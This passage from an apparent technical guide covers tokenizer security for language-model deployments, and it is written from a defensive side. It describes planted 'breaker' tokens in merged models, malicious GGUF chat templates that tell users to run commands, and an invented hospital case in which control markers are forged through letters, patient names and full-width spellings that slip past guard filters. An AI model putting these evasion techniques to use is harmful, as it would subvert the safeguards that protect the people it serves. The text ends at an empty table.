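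The attacker adds only one vocabulary entry and its row to the donor. Liu and colleagues tried this on all 20 ordered pairs of five small models. In 10 of the pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the merged model's replies on at least one of three prompt sets, but in no more than 5 percent of the donor's replies on any of them. One Gemma-2-2B donor worked against 13 bases, with a separate planted row for each. On eight of those bases, the token appeared in more than 99 percent of replies on average. The attacker chooses the token's text, which could be an insult, a hidden watermark or a string that swamps the reply.

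Standard checks did poorly. A scanner based on Land and Bartolo's search for under-trained tokens missed the planted token in all 20 pairs. Breaker tokens scored in the middle of the donor's ordinary vocabulary on a measure of how unusual a row is, so any threshold strict enough to catch them would reject many legitimate tokens. Fine-tuning the merged model suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the training text. The token still appeared in more than 87 percent of replies to Wikipedia passages. Averaging the model's weights with a clean copy didn't remove it either.

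Liu and colleagues describe a workflow that, before deployment, quarantines or tests each row the merging tool creates. A team can test the rows by running the merged model on varied prompts and counting how often each new token appears. The hospital doesn't face this risk when it adds its own terms, but it would if it copied another medical model's vocabulary.

### Accidental drift

Most unexpected tokenizer changes are probably mistakes. Verma and Zhang's *When Tokenizers Drift*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, describes engineers who copy a tokenizer from another project or download the latest version without checking it. The model still runs, and the first symptom may be a larger bill.

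To measure the effect, they altered the joining rules in the tokenizers of five small models and encoded the same English, Hindi and Chinese sentences before and after. The number of tokens per character rose from 0.321 to between 0.641 and 0.731, an increase of 2 to 2.3 times. A 4,000-token window that had held about 12,500 characters of English now held about 5,900. At their assumed price of $8 per million tokens, 1,000 requests of 1,500 characters each would cost $8.17 on GPT-2 instead of $3.85.

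The researchers chose an edit that would inflate the counts, so these figures show how bad drift can be rather than its usual size. All five models started at 0.321, which suggests they share a tokenizer design. For GPT-2, the article gives separate results by language.

| Language | Tokens per character before | After | Increase, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.321 | 0.681 | 112 |
| Chinese | 0.460 | 0.984 | 114 |
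| Hindi | 0.875 | 1.531 | 75 |

Verma and Zhang's figures show a barely higher percentage increase for Chinese than for English and a lower one for Hindi, although they write that both were higher. Hindi had the largest absolute increase, and it was already the most expensive of the three.

One recommendation is to keep a small set of sentences in several languages and raise an alert if the average number of tokens per character changes by more than 10 to 15 percent. This works well for detecting drift, which tends to affect a lot of text at once, but poorly for detecting deliberate remapping. In NVIDIA's example, "Deny" is one token before and after the attack, so the average doesn't change. Legitimate changes would also trigger the alert. When the hospital added domain tokens, the letter full of drug names went from 640 tokens to 480, a 25 percent drop.

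The same article demonstrates a deliberate change to the normaliser instead of the vocabulary. In a chatbot built on an altered copy of TinyLlama, a small open model, a customer's "yes" led the surrounding software to download a harmless file that antivirus testers use. The software ran any reply that looked like a command, which few careful teams would allow. A normaliser rewrites only the input, so the model presumably repeated the altered text in its reply. Verma and Zhang blurred the details for safety, so it isn't clear exactly how the attack worked.

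### Comparing files with an approved copy

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. Verma and Zhang advise saving the hash of every tokenizer file, comparing it at each release and whenever the model loads, and blocking the release if it has changed unexpectedly. This catches drift and every kind of edit described above, provided the change came after the team approved its copy.

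The check covers only the files on the team's list. Verma and Zhang name tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt and tokenizer_config.json, but not chat_template.jinja, where some models keep the chat template. If the hospital serves its model from a GGUF file, the team also has to hash that file and compare its vocabulary with the approved one after conversion.

NVIDIA stresses that integrity checks have to happen at runtime, because an attacker can alter the cached tokenizer file or point the software to a different cache after an earlier check has passed. An attacker can also defeat the check by replacing the stored hash, so the approved hashes should be kept where the account running the model cannot change them.

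A changed hash does not show what changed, since even saving tokenizer.json again with different spacing alters it. Comparing the two versions of the file entry by entry shows whether the difference is formatting, a new version of the joining rules or a single remapped word. Drift usually produces many differences with an obvious origin, such as another project's tokenizer. One or two altered entries that nobody can explain deserve a security investigation.

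No publisher can supply a hash for a customised tokenizer that only the hospital has. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists reproducible builds, which always produce an identical file from the same inputs, among the defences for model files. The hospital could keep the publisher's original tokenizer and the script that adds its tokens, then run the script again on a separate machine. If the resulting file's hash differs from that of the file in production, something other than the script has changed the production file.

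### Pinning a repository revision

Software that loads a tokenizer from a public hub by name normally receives the newest version, so whoever controls the repository can change which tokenizer the software uses. To prevent this, a developer can pin the download to a commit hash, which identifies one state of the repository. Pinning to a branch or a version tag is weaker, because the repository's owner can move either to different files.

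Few projects do this. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched the 50,000 top open-source repositories on GitHub, found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's Transformers library and analysed their code automatically. They rated 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and two as safe. Their figure of 99 percent misconfigured fits these counts only if it includes the partially safe repositories. Without them, the share is 97 percent. The survey measures exposure, not harm, and many of these repositories may be examples or experiments that nobody runs in production.

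Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that when an author deletes a Hugging Face account, an attacker may be able to register the same name and upload a model under it. Code that loads the model by name alone would then load the attacker's files. Code that pins a specific commit should fail instead, because the new repository would not contain that commit.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models from two actors, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the larger campaign, the attackers uploaded two models with a remote-control program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software does not read. They later rewrote both chat templates so that the model would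 ask its user to run a command that unpacks the program. Someone who had pinned the earlier commit would have kept the harmless template, but the hidden program would still have been in the file. The attackers changed templates, not vocabularies, and the scanning tool Düzgün released checks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so the scan does not show how common altered vocabularies are.

Pinning a revision doesn't help if that revision was already tampered with, and it doesn't protect the local copy after the download. Developers can also pin only part of a model, because the Transformers library loads the weights and the tokenizer through separate calls, each with its own revision setting. If a team pins only the weights, the tokenizer still comes from whatever version is in the repository at the time. Hinds and Kammel have written a rule for Bandit, a free scanner for Python code,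 that flags downloads without a pinned revision.

### Signed model packages

A hash shows that two copies match, but a hash published next to the file gives no protection if an attacker controls the page. The publisher can instead sign a list of the package's file hashes. Others can verify the signature, and an attacker cannot forge it without the publisher's signing credentials. Holmes recommends model-transparency, an open-source project that signs the entire model package and records who signed it, which build process produced it and when. A companion tool for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run their servers, prevents any model that fails verification from starting.

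A valid signature shows who signed a package but doesn't show that the package is safe. A publisher can sign a package without noticing that someone altered the tokenizer earlier in the build, and an attacker can validly sign a malicious donor model under his own name. Kasimir Schulz, HiddenLayer's director of security research, told Dark Reading that checksums and signatures work if someone has already shown the model to be safe. He added that no free public scanner for altered tokenizers existed at the time, so a team that wants such proof has to examine the vocabulary itself. Holmes similarly says that provenance reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee safety.

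Customising a tokenizer also breaks the publisher's signature. Once the hospital adds `@@order`, the file no longer matches the signed list. The hospital should verify the original before editing it, then sign its own version. If it turns verification off because the edited file fails, it also loses protection for the weights. A later section covers who should approve and sign the new version.

### Checking that strings and IDs match one to one

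Hashes, pins and signatures all depend on an earlier version that someone trusts. A team can check one property of a vocabulary without any reference copy, which is that each string has exactly one ID and each ID exactly one string. For any two different strings *s* and *s′* in the vocabulary *V*:

*V*(*s*) ≠ *V*(*s′*)

NVIDIA's altered file fails a check for duplicate token IDs, because "deny" and "allow" both have the ID 3499. The check is quick and covers every entry, whereas test sentences cover only the tokens that occur in them. However, it detects few of the changes described in this section.

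| Change | One-to-one check | Tokens per character |
|---|---|---|
| "deny" given the ID of "allow" | Detects it | No change |
| The two IDs swapped | Misses it | No change |
| One output string replaced, as in HiddenLayer's attack | Misses it | Little or no change |
| Joining rules altered | Misses it | Large change |
| Normaliser altered | Misses it | Often little change |
| Breaker token added to a donor | Misses it | Little or no change |

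HiddenLayer's edit passes because the ID still has a single string, although it is the wrong one. Encoding a text and decoding it again doesn't detect a swap either, because it returns the original text exactly.

If the same string appears twice in the vocabulary of a tokenizer.json file with different IDs, Python's standard JSON reader keeps only the last entry and gives no warning. A check that runs on the loaded data will therefore miss the duplicate. Looking for IDs that have no string can reveal it, although some legitimate vocabularies have gaps. Special tokens often appear in both the main vocabulary and the list of added tokens, which is harmless if the ID is the same in both. Running the check on the publisher's original file first shows which irregularities were already there.

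A team investigating a suspected attack also needs records of the token IDs. NVIDIA warns that text-only logs can hide the change. If the hospital had logged the IDs, an investigator could decode them with the approved vocabulary and see that the model had received "mcg/kg" where the letter said "mg/kg".

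## Testing a proposed tokenizer change

A tokenizer file can match its approved hash and still be unsafe, because the approved version may contain a mistake. Reviewers find such mistakes by testing the change before anyone approves it. The example here and all its results are invented.

A hospital's assistant summarises referral letters with an open model whose tokenizer has 32,000 entries and no normaliser. The chat template puts confirmed pharmacy and laboratory records from the hospital's software in the system message, and each letter arrives as a tool result. Two guard filters check the letters, one using a list of forbidden strings and the other a small classifier with its own tokenizer. The team proposes to put each confirmed dose between `@@dose` and `@@/dose`, and each laboratory result between `@@lab` and `@@/lab`, then fine-tune the model to give figures inside these markers priority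 over anything in a letter. It also wants to switch on NFKC normalisation to tidy scanned letters.

The tests run in this order, so that the cheap ones catch faults before the team pays for fine-tuning.

| Test | Input | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| File comparison | Old and new tokenizer files | Only the changes the team declared | The files contain a change nobody has reviewed |
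| Reachability | Each marker, typed into each kind of message | The marker's ID appears only where the template put it | Anyone who can write that message can forge the marker |
| Altered spellings | Variants of each marker in all four normal forms | No marker ID | A rule rebuilds the marker from text a filter may miss |
| Guard agreement | Texts that give the main model the same IDs | Each guard gives them the same verdict | A sender can get past the guard without changing what the model receives |
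| Round trip | Accents, emoji, code and clinical notation | The decoded bytes equal the original | The tokenizer loses or rewrites text |
| New embeddings | Every ID the tokenizer can produce | Each ID has a row, and training has changed each new row | The server may crash, or the model has not learned the token |
| Benign corpus | 10,000 archived letters | The same IDs as before | The change affects ordinary work |
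| Injection | Letters containing forged records | About as few successes as on the current system | The change helps attackers |

### Comparing the files field by field

The reviewers load both versions and list every vocabulary entry, joining rule, flag and setting that differs, including the chat template. A line-by-line text comparison works less well, because saving a file again can move or reformat lines without changing their meaning. The team had declared a normaliser, four new tokens and a longer template, and the comparison showed all of these and a fifth token that the team had not declared.

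| New entry | ID | `special` | `normalized` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@@dose` | 32000 | on | off |
| `@@/dose` | 32001 | on | off |
| `@@lab` | 32002 | off | on |
| `@@/lab` | 32003 | off | on |
| A patient's surname | 32004 | off | on |

One developer had registered the dose markers with `add_special_tokens`. A week later, a colleague added the laboratory markers with `add_tokens`, which has the opposite defaults. The surname came from a tool that learns frequent terms from a hospital's own letters. Someone had tried the tool and left some of its entries in place.

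### The reachability test

The reviewers type each marker into every kind of message and check which IDs the model would receive, using the program that will serve the model. The counting rule in Zhan and colleagues' audit would skip all four markers here, because it leaves out any marker that the template itself writes.

The hospital therefore compares sequences. If *S(t)* is the list of control-token IDs in the finished prompt, in order, when a message contains the text *t*, then for every marker *t* and some harmless text *t₀*:

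*S(t)* = *S(t₀)*

When the letter is harmless, the list contains ID 32002 once, from the laboratory record in the system message. When the letter contains `@@lab`, 32002 appears a second time, later in the list. A test that checked only whether 32002 was present would pass both prompts.

The hospital's server encodes user messages and tool results with `split_special_tokens` on, and everything else with it off. The table shows what the model received when a reviewer typed each opening marker. The closing markers gave the same pattern.

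| Where the reviewer typed the marker | `@@dose` | `@@lab` |
|---|---|---|
| User message | ordinary pieces | ID 32002 |
| Tool result (the letter) | ordinary pieces | ID 32002 |
| System message (the patient's name) | ID 32000 | ID 32002 |
| An earlier reply from the assistant | ID 32000 | ID 32002 |

The option doesn't cover `@@lab`, which lacks the special flag, so a reviewer who tried only `@@dose` in a letter would have missed the fault. The system message also fails, because the template copies in the patient's name, which patients type into a booking form. Untrusted text therefore enters through a message the server treats as trusted.

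It is easy to forget to test the model's earlier replies. If a letter contains `@@dose`, the model may copy those characters into its summary as ordinary tokens. On the next turn, the server encodes the summary again as part of the conversation, and the same characters become the single ID 32000.

A test may find nothing because it is broken, for instance because someone mistyped the marker. As a control, the reviewers repeat the test with the option off everywhere, and every marker should then produce its ID. Zhan and colleagues similarly checked, for every case in their experiments, that the prompt meant to contain reserved IDs did contain them and that the prompts they compared were the same outside the untrusted text.

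### Altered spellings

A useful input for testing the four normal forms is `@@dose` with a fullwidth first @ and an "é" in place of the "e", because each form turns it into a different string. The markers themselves are plain ASCII, so all four forms leave them unchanged.

| Form | First character | Last letter |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | wide @ | é as one character |
| NFD | wide @ | e and a separate accent |
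| NFKC | plain @ | é as one character |
| NFKD | plain @ | e and a separate accent |

All four should produce ordinary pieces, since "dosé" is not "dose". If a later version of the tokenizer stripped accents, this input would expose the problem.

The reviewers also need to test spellings that differ from the marker in other ways. Zhan and colleagues searched for substitutes using swapped, missing and extra letters, digits in place of letters, case changes, look-alike characters, and invisible characters. Most of these should never match a marker, so a match would suggest that the reviewers had overlooked a rule.

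The proposed tokenizer produced ID 32002 for `@@lab` written with a full-width @. NFKC also converted the full-width spelling of `@@dose` to the exact marker, but the tokenizer split it into ordinary pieces because `normalized` was off for that token.

### Proving that no text can produce a marker

Nobody can test every spelling. Unicode has at least two other characters that NFKC converts to @, and at least 15 others that it converts to each letter in "lab", including wide, circled and mathematical versions. So `@@lab` has at least 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 36,864 spellings that the proposed tokenizer would turn into the marker. By comparison, Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered strings in total.

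If none of 16,415 randomly chosen strings produces a marker, the true failure rate is below about 0.02 percent by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). But an attacker does not choose strings at random and needs only one that produces a marker.

For the normaliser, the reviewers can replace the search with a complete check. They pass each of Unicode's 1,112,064 possible characters through it separately and list those whose output contains a character used in a marker. The list is complete for NFKC, which never combines several characters into an ASCII one, but it would not be complete for a rule that deletes characters or replaces whole strings.

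They can also prove that an encoder is safe. Suppose the hospital encodes message text with a copy of the tokenizer that has no markers, as in nameless tokenization. Four facts about the copy are then enough:

- its table of added tokens contains no control token;
- every control token's ID lies outside the trained vocabulary, so the joining rules cannot produce it;
- the ID it uses for input it cannot encode is not a control token;
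- its post-processor inserts no control tokens.

Each is a check on a finite list. Together they show that no text can produce a control token, so the zero failures that Yang and colleagues found for such an encoder follow from its design. This protects only text encoded with the copy. The server might still encode the patient's name with the ordinary tokenizer, so the hospital also has to run the reachability test on every route by which text enters a prompt.

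The file comparison and the check that every ID has an embedding row are exhaustive. The round trips, the archived letters and the tests on guards and attacks cover only samples, so the value of a pass depends on how well the reviewers chose those samples.

### Agreement with the guards

The reviewers encode every test string with the main tokenizer and group the strings that have identical ID lists, because the main model cannot tell these strings apart. A guard fails the test if it blocks some strings in a group and passes others. Under the proposed tokenizer, the plain and wide spellings of `@@lab` fell into one group, and the string list failed because it blocked the plain spelling but passed the wide one.

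The classifier labelled both spellings "harmless" because nobody had trained it on the hospital's markers. Its verdicts agreed, but it caught only 6 of 100 forged records. A test of guard agreement should therefore also measure the share of forged records that the guard catches.

The reviewers also counted the tokens in each of the 10,000 archived letters with the classifier's own tokenizer. In 37 letters the count exceeded the classifier's limit of 512 tokens, although each of these had fewer than 512 under the main tokenizer. The server had been sending the classifier only the first part of such letters.

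### Round trips and why ASCII tests mislead

For a round-trip test, the reviewers encode a text, decode the IDs and compare the result with the original byte by byte, because two encodings of the same accented letter look identical. They also turn off any decoder options that drop special tokens or tidy spaces, since those would change the decoded text. The table shows the results with NFKC on.

| Input | Result |
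|---|---|
| "Zoë" with a separate accent (5 bytes) | "Zoë" with a one-character ë (4 bytes) |
| A family emoji made of several joined characters | unchanged |
| The information sign ℹ | the letter i |
| "250 µg" with the micro sign | "250 μg" with the Greek letter mu |
| Ten lines of indented code | unchanged |

The change to "Zoë" is harmless to a reader, but it can stop a program from matching the name with a patient record. The two spellings of micrograms look the same on most screens, but the hospital's dose checker searches each summary for the micro sign, so it would have missed these doses.

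An ASCII-only test set would have missed all of this. It would also miss most of the damage from an encoder that skips the pre-tokenizer and calls the subword model directly.

| Fault | ASCII input that passes | Input that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC rebuilds a marker | `@@dose` in all four normal forms | `@@lab` with a wide @ |
| NFKC flattens exponents | "7.2 x 10^9" | "7.2 × 10⁹" |
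| The shortcut drops separate accents | "Zoe" | "Zoë" with a separate accent |
| The shortcut returns nothing for emoji | ":-)" | any emoji |

The test set includes indented code because the shortcut also drops leading spaces, which bare control strings don't have. For the other characters, the reviewers can list every distinct character in the archived letters and use each at least once.

### The new embeddings

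The highest ID in the proposed tokenizer was 32004, but the embedding table had only 32,002 rows. The first developer had resized it after adding the dose markers, and nobody had resized it since. A letter that produced `@@lab` would have caused a failed lookup and possibly a crash. To continue testing, the team deleted the surname, resized the table to 32,004 rows and fine-tuned the model.

The reviewers had saved the new rows beforehand, so they could measure how far training moved each one. If *e* is a row before training and *e′* the same row afterwards:

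change = ‖*e′* − *e*‖ / ‖*e*‖

| Marker | Appearances in the training text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| `@@dose` | 9,200 | 0.44 |
| `@@/dose` | 9,200 | 0.41 |
| `@@lab` | 38 | 0.03 |
| `@@/lab` | 38 | 0.03 |

The model had learned almost nothing about the laboratory markers. The library's default starting values give an opening marker and its closing marker nearly identical embedding rows, so the reviewers measured the distance between each pair after training. The laboratory pair was still almost identical, and the model could not have told from the markers alone where a record ended.

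A team that plans to reuse a reserved token can check the length of its embedding row. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a LessWrong post, describes a plot of row lengths for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. About 936 tokens, which were reserved special tokens and a few single bytes, formed a separate group with very short rows. An unused token's row should fall in such a group.

### Archived letters

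The reviewers encoded 10,000 archived letters with the old tokenizer and with the one first proposed, which still contained the surname, and compared the IDs. None of the letters contained a marker, so the IDs should have been identical, but they differed for 2,316 letters. The table counts each letter once, under its most serious change.

| Cause | Letters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-breaking space became an ordinary space | 1,410 | None on meaning |
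| Micro sign became the Greek letter mu | 702 | The dose checker misses the unit |
| Superscript or fraction became ordinary digits | 183 | The value changes |
| The surname became a single token | 21 | The model receives an untrained token |

The 183 altered values would be enough reason to reject NFKC. It rewrote 23 percent of the letters, most of which needed no cleanup.

With NFKC removed and message text going through an encoder without markers, all 10,000 letters kept their original IDs. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the true share of letters that change is probably below 0.03 percent, provided the archive resembles the letters the hospital will receive. If a new clinic sends letters in another script, those letters would need their own sample.

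### Rerunning the injection tests

The last test needs the fine-tuned model. The reviewers added a false dose or laboratory result to each of 400 archived letters. They used the exact markers in 100 letters, altered spellings of them in another 100, and plain words imitating a confirmed record in the other 200. An attack succeeded if the summary reported the false figure as confirmed. The corrected system has the settings listed at the end of the section.

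| System | Successful attacks out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Current | 14 |
| Proposed | 187 |
| Corrected | 22 |

Scoring can distort such a comparison. If a summary reaches its length limit before it mentions the false figure, the attack counts as a failure, so a system that writes longer summaries looks safer than it is. Zhan and colleagues found that Seed-OSS-36B hit a 1,536-token limit in 11.8 percent of its replies to the attack with reserved IDs, and they raised its limit to 4,096. They also found one case in the InjecAgent benchmark in which the user's tool and the attacker's tool had the same name, so nobody could tell a legitimate call from a hijacked one. The same problem would arise in the hospital example if the false dose happened to equal the real one.

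The proposed system is plainly worse than the current one. To judge the gap between 22 and 14, the reviewers counted the letters on which the two systems disagreed. In the first run, 9 attacks succeeded only on the corrected system and 1 succeeded only on the current one. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With *b* disagreements one way and *c* the other, the exact McNemar test that Zhan and colleagues used gives

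*p* = 2 × min(Pr[*X* ≤ *b*], Pr[*X* ≥ *b*]), where *X* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses

Ten tosses of a fair coin give at most one head, or at most one tail, with probability 22/1,024, so *p* is 0.021. But a single run is weak evidence. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, 0.8 to 23.7 percent of individual outcomes changed between identical runs. The hospital's second and third runs split 8 to 2 (*p* = 0.11) and 6 to 3 (*p* = 0.51).

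Zhan and colleagues accept a difference only if it is significant in every run, and by that rule the hospital had found no increase. The rule guards against reporting an effect that doesn't exist. For a reviewer, approving a less safe system is the worse mistake, and all three runs showed some increase.

It was better for the hospital to decide in advance how large an increase it would accept, and to approve the change only if the whole confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) lay below that limit. Zhan and colleagues used a similar test to check whether the extra tokens in one of their comparisons mattered. On Qwen3-8B, 400 cases were too few to show that the effect was within their margin of 4.8 points. The measured effect was 1.4 points, but the interval ran from −3.0 to 6.0.

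The hospital had chosen a limit of 3 points. In its first run the increase was 2.0 points, but the interval ran from about 0.5 to 3.5, so the hospital could not approve the change. With 1,600 letters the increase was 1.1 points and the interval ran from 0.4 to 1.9. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used plain words, which no tokenizer setting can block.

### What a vocabulary discloses

A trained vocabulary lists strings that occurred often in its training text, so publishing a tokenizer reveals something about that text. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, contain a Reddit user's name as a single token. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the first study of whether an outsider can use a vocabulary to tell if a particular collection of text was in its training data.

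In one study, researchers collected about 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites and trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites. To test whether a site was in that half, the attacker trains 96 other tokenizers on similar text, some with the site and some without, and notes which rare tokens appear only when it is included. The more of these tokens the original tokenizer's published vocabulary contains, the more likely the site was in its training text.

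The method's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen included site above a randomly chosen excluded one, was 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 for one of 200,000. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens give the training text away. In their simplified model, a string *t* enters the vocabulary *V* if its frequency in the training text *C* reaches a threshold *θ*:

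*t* ∈ *V* if and only if freq*_C*(*t*) ≥ *θ*

Suppose a string must occur 500 times to become a token. If it occurs 460 times on other websites and 60 times on one particular site, it becomes a token only if the training text includes that site. A common word becomes a token either way, so its presence is not evidence that the site was included. Jain and colleagues measured how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens. With at most 20 extra tokenizers instead of 96, they reached an AUC of 0.875 on the largest vocabulary. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their method identified more sites than the earlier method on the two largest vocabularies and fewer on the three smaller ones.

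Deleting rare tokens, the obvious defence, worked poorly. On the 200,000-token vocabulary, removing tokens with fewer than 32 occurrences left the AUC at 0.877, and a limit of 64 lowered it only to 0.768. A limit of 256 lowered it to about 0.59 but removed roughly 115,000 tokens. On the 80,000-token vocabulary, the attack's AUC was higher with the limit of 32 (0.823) than with no defence (0.750), probably because Jain and colleagues retuned the attack for the defended tokenizers but not for the undefended ones. All these results come from byte-pair tokenizers and one collection of English websites, and they apply to an attacker who has similar text and knows how the tokenizer was trained.

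Sometimes the entries are revealing without any statistics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* that 46.6 percent of the longer Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary came from pornography, gambling and other unwanted content. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings first, so a token's ID indicates roughly how common it was. They used this to estimate that pages related to one performer made up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, a figure only OpenAI could check.

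A model's weights can reveal similar things. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* breaks the output table into ranked directions and lists the tokens that score highest on each. On Gemma-2-2B, the leading direction consists mainly of English words printed with the old long s, which suggests that Google trained the model on many scanned pre-nineteenth-century books. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions contain words the author considered unfit to print, and they remained after instruction tuning. Interpreting these lists is subjective, and the paper covers only three models. But the analysis takes minutes, so a hospital could run it before sharing a fine-tuned model.

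An outsider can't use the statistical attacks to learn about the hospital's letters, because the publisher trained the original vocabulary and the team chose the four markers by hand. But the single entry for the patient's surname reveals that the hospital holds letters about someone with that name. The surname passed the term-learning tool's frequency limit because the patient had a long illness and 340 letters. Requiring each term to appear in letters about a minimum number of different patients would have excluded it. Someone should also read the list of new terms before the file leaves the hospital.

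### Findings and corrected settings

| Test | Proposed change | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| File comparison | Marker pairs with different flags, and an undeclared surname | Only declared changes |
| Reachability | `@@lab` forgeable in every message, `@@dose` through patients' names and earlier replies | No forged markers |
| Altered spellings | Wide `@@lab` produces the marker | No marker ID |
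| Guard agreement | String list misses wide `@@lab`, and the classifier catches 6 of 100 forged records | String list blocks both spellings, and the classifier catches 91 of 100 |
| Round trip | Accents, symbols and the micro sign change | Every string returns exactly |
| New embeddings | Three IDs without rows, and laboratory markers barely trained | Every ID has a row, and all four new rows have changed |
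| Benign corpus | 2,316 of 10,000 letters change | None change |
| Injection | 187 successes in 400, against 14 on the current system | An increase of 1.1 points over the current system on 1,600 letters |
| Disclosure | A patient's surname in the vocabulary | No terms learned from letters |

| Setting | Proposed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | NFKC | None |
| Flags on the four markers | `special` on and `normalized` off for the dose pair only | `special` on and `normalized` off for all four |
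| Encoder for letters, user messages, patients' names and earlier replies | The full tokenizer, with `split_special_tokens` on for some messages | A copy without control tokens, for all of them |
| Embedding table | 32,002 rows | 32,004 rows |
| Training examples with laboratory markers | 38 | 9,000 |
| String list | Checks the original letter | Checks the original and a normalised copy |
| Classifier | Not trained on the markers, and receives the first 512 tokens | Fine-tuned on forged records, and receives the whole letter in overlapping segments |

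## Approving, recording and monitoring the change

The hospital's corrected tokenizer passed its tests with one set of files, one version of the software that loads them and one pair of guard filters. A change to any of these can invalidate that result, so the team has to decide in advance when to retest and who can reject a change. It also needs a way to detect faults that the tests missed.

### What should trigger a review

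Developers often don't think of a tokenizer edit as a security change. The colleague who registered the laboratory markers probably saw a small addition to work someone else had already done. The trigger for review should therefore be something a program can detect, such as a new file hash or version number, rather than the developer's opinion of whether the change matters.

| Change | What it can do | Tests to repeat first |
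|---|---|---|
| A new, renamed or deleted token | Gives senders a new string to forge, or leaves an ID without a trained row | File comparison, reachability, new embeddings |
| A changed flag, including one that a later `add_special_tokens` call switches off | Takes a marker out of the reach of `split_special_tokens` | Reachability, altered spellings |
| A normaliser rule | Rebuilds text that a filter has already passed | Altered spellings, guard agreement, round trip |
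| The chat template | Copies untrusted text into a message that the server trusts | Reachability, for every message and field |
| A guard, its tokenizer or its length limit | Changes what the guard reads | Guard agreement, token counts |
| The library or server that loads the tokenizer | Changes the IDs while every tokenizer file stays the same | Archived letters, round trip, reachability |
| A new source of untrusted text | Lets outsiders write where only staff wrote before | Reachability, injection |

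Hashes and version numbers don't show a change in who can write the model's input. If the hospital lets patients fill in a field that receptionists used to type, the tokenizer and template stay the same, but an attacker gains a new way in. The team therefore has to ask who can write the text whenever someone connects a new form or data feed. Any change that requires fine-tuning needs the full set of tests, because fine-tuning also changes the weights.

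### Library upgrades as tokenizer changes

Upgrading a library can change how a tokenizer behaves even when a team's own files stay the same, as with version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers. Hugging Face explained in December 2025 that version 4 had two tokenizers for every model, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust, which sometimes behaved differently and caused subtle bugs. Version 5 has one tokenizer class per model and prefers the Rust engine.

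According to Hugging Face's release notes for the new version, reproduced in *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, the library chooses among four engines based on which files and packages it finds. A test machine and a production server with different packages installed could therefore tokenize the same files with different engines.

The same release changed where the library saves some settings and what several functions return. The right-hand column of the next table is inferred from the release notes, not taken from reported incidents.

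| Change in version 5 | Check that could stop working without an error |
|---|---|
| `special_tokens_map` no longer includes extra special tokens | A filter that takes its list of forbidden markers from this map loses the hospital's four |
| `apply_chat_template` returns a dictionary by default instead of a plain list of IDs | A monitor that asks whether 32000 is "in" the result searches the field names and never finds it |
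| `decode` returns a list when it receives a batch of replies | A filter that asks whether "stop insulin" is "in" the result finds it only if a whole reply consists of those two words |
| Newly saved tokenizers keep added tokens in tokenizer.json, with no separate file for them | A hash check that covers only the old separate file misses later edits to the markers |

Each of these would disable a safeguard without affecting the summaries, so nobody using the assistant would notice.

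Version 5 also changed the input some models receive. In the notes for version 5.3.0, reproduced in *New Model additions*, Hugging Face reports that Unigram tokenizers "were missing the spm precompiled charsmap support". This binary character map can hold the same conversions as NFKC. Without it, a tokenizer would leave full-width letters unchanged, and a guard model with a Unigram tokenizer, trained on converted text, could miss a blocked word written in those letters. The fault may have lasted up to 37 days for a team that upgraded at once, since overctrl's copy of the library's *release notes* (2026) dates version 5.0.0 to January 26, 2026 and version 5.3.0 to March 4. Version 5.3.0 also restored a custom pre-tokenizer for the Olmo3 model and dealt with models whose configuration files name the wrong tokenizer class.

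A wrong class name in a configuration file can be harmless until the software changes. The vLLM project ran into this problem while preparing its server for version 5 of Transformers, according to a March 2026 bug report, vLLM's *[Transformers v5] Base model and LoRA used in test has incorrect `tokenizer_config.json`* (2026). A test that compares a model's reply with a stored one failed because one contained the colour code #f07733 and the other #f07700. The developer who filed the report blamed the model's configuration file.

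Small upgrades need the same care. Patch releases normally contain only fixes, but version 4.57.2 of Transformers mainly changed how some Mistral tokenizers worked, according to release notes reproduced by CodSpeed, a service that measures software performance. It also introduced a bug in `local_files_only`, a setting that stops the library from downloading anything and that careful teams are the most likely to use. The maintainers withdrew the release and apologised that their automated tests hadn't caught the bug.

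Hugging Face's *Migrating from previous packages* explains that version 4 of Transformers made the Rust tokenizers the default, and that these handle tokens beyond the length limit differently from the Python ones. A guard that reads a long letter in overlapping segments may depend on how the tokenizer handles those extra tokens.

The best defence is to encode the same texts with the old and new versions and compare the IDs, which is how Hugging Face found the missing character map. As in the round-trip test, the texts have to include non-ASCII characters. Comparing IDs would reveal none of the failures in the table, so after an upgrade the team also has to give each safeguard one known violation and confirm that it still reacts.

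### What published guidance covers

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists secure development tasks for AI models and gives each a priority. Organisations outside government can adopt the tasks voluntarily. None of the tasks mentions tokenizers, but several apply to them in general terms.

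| NIST task | Priority | Meaning for a tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
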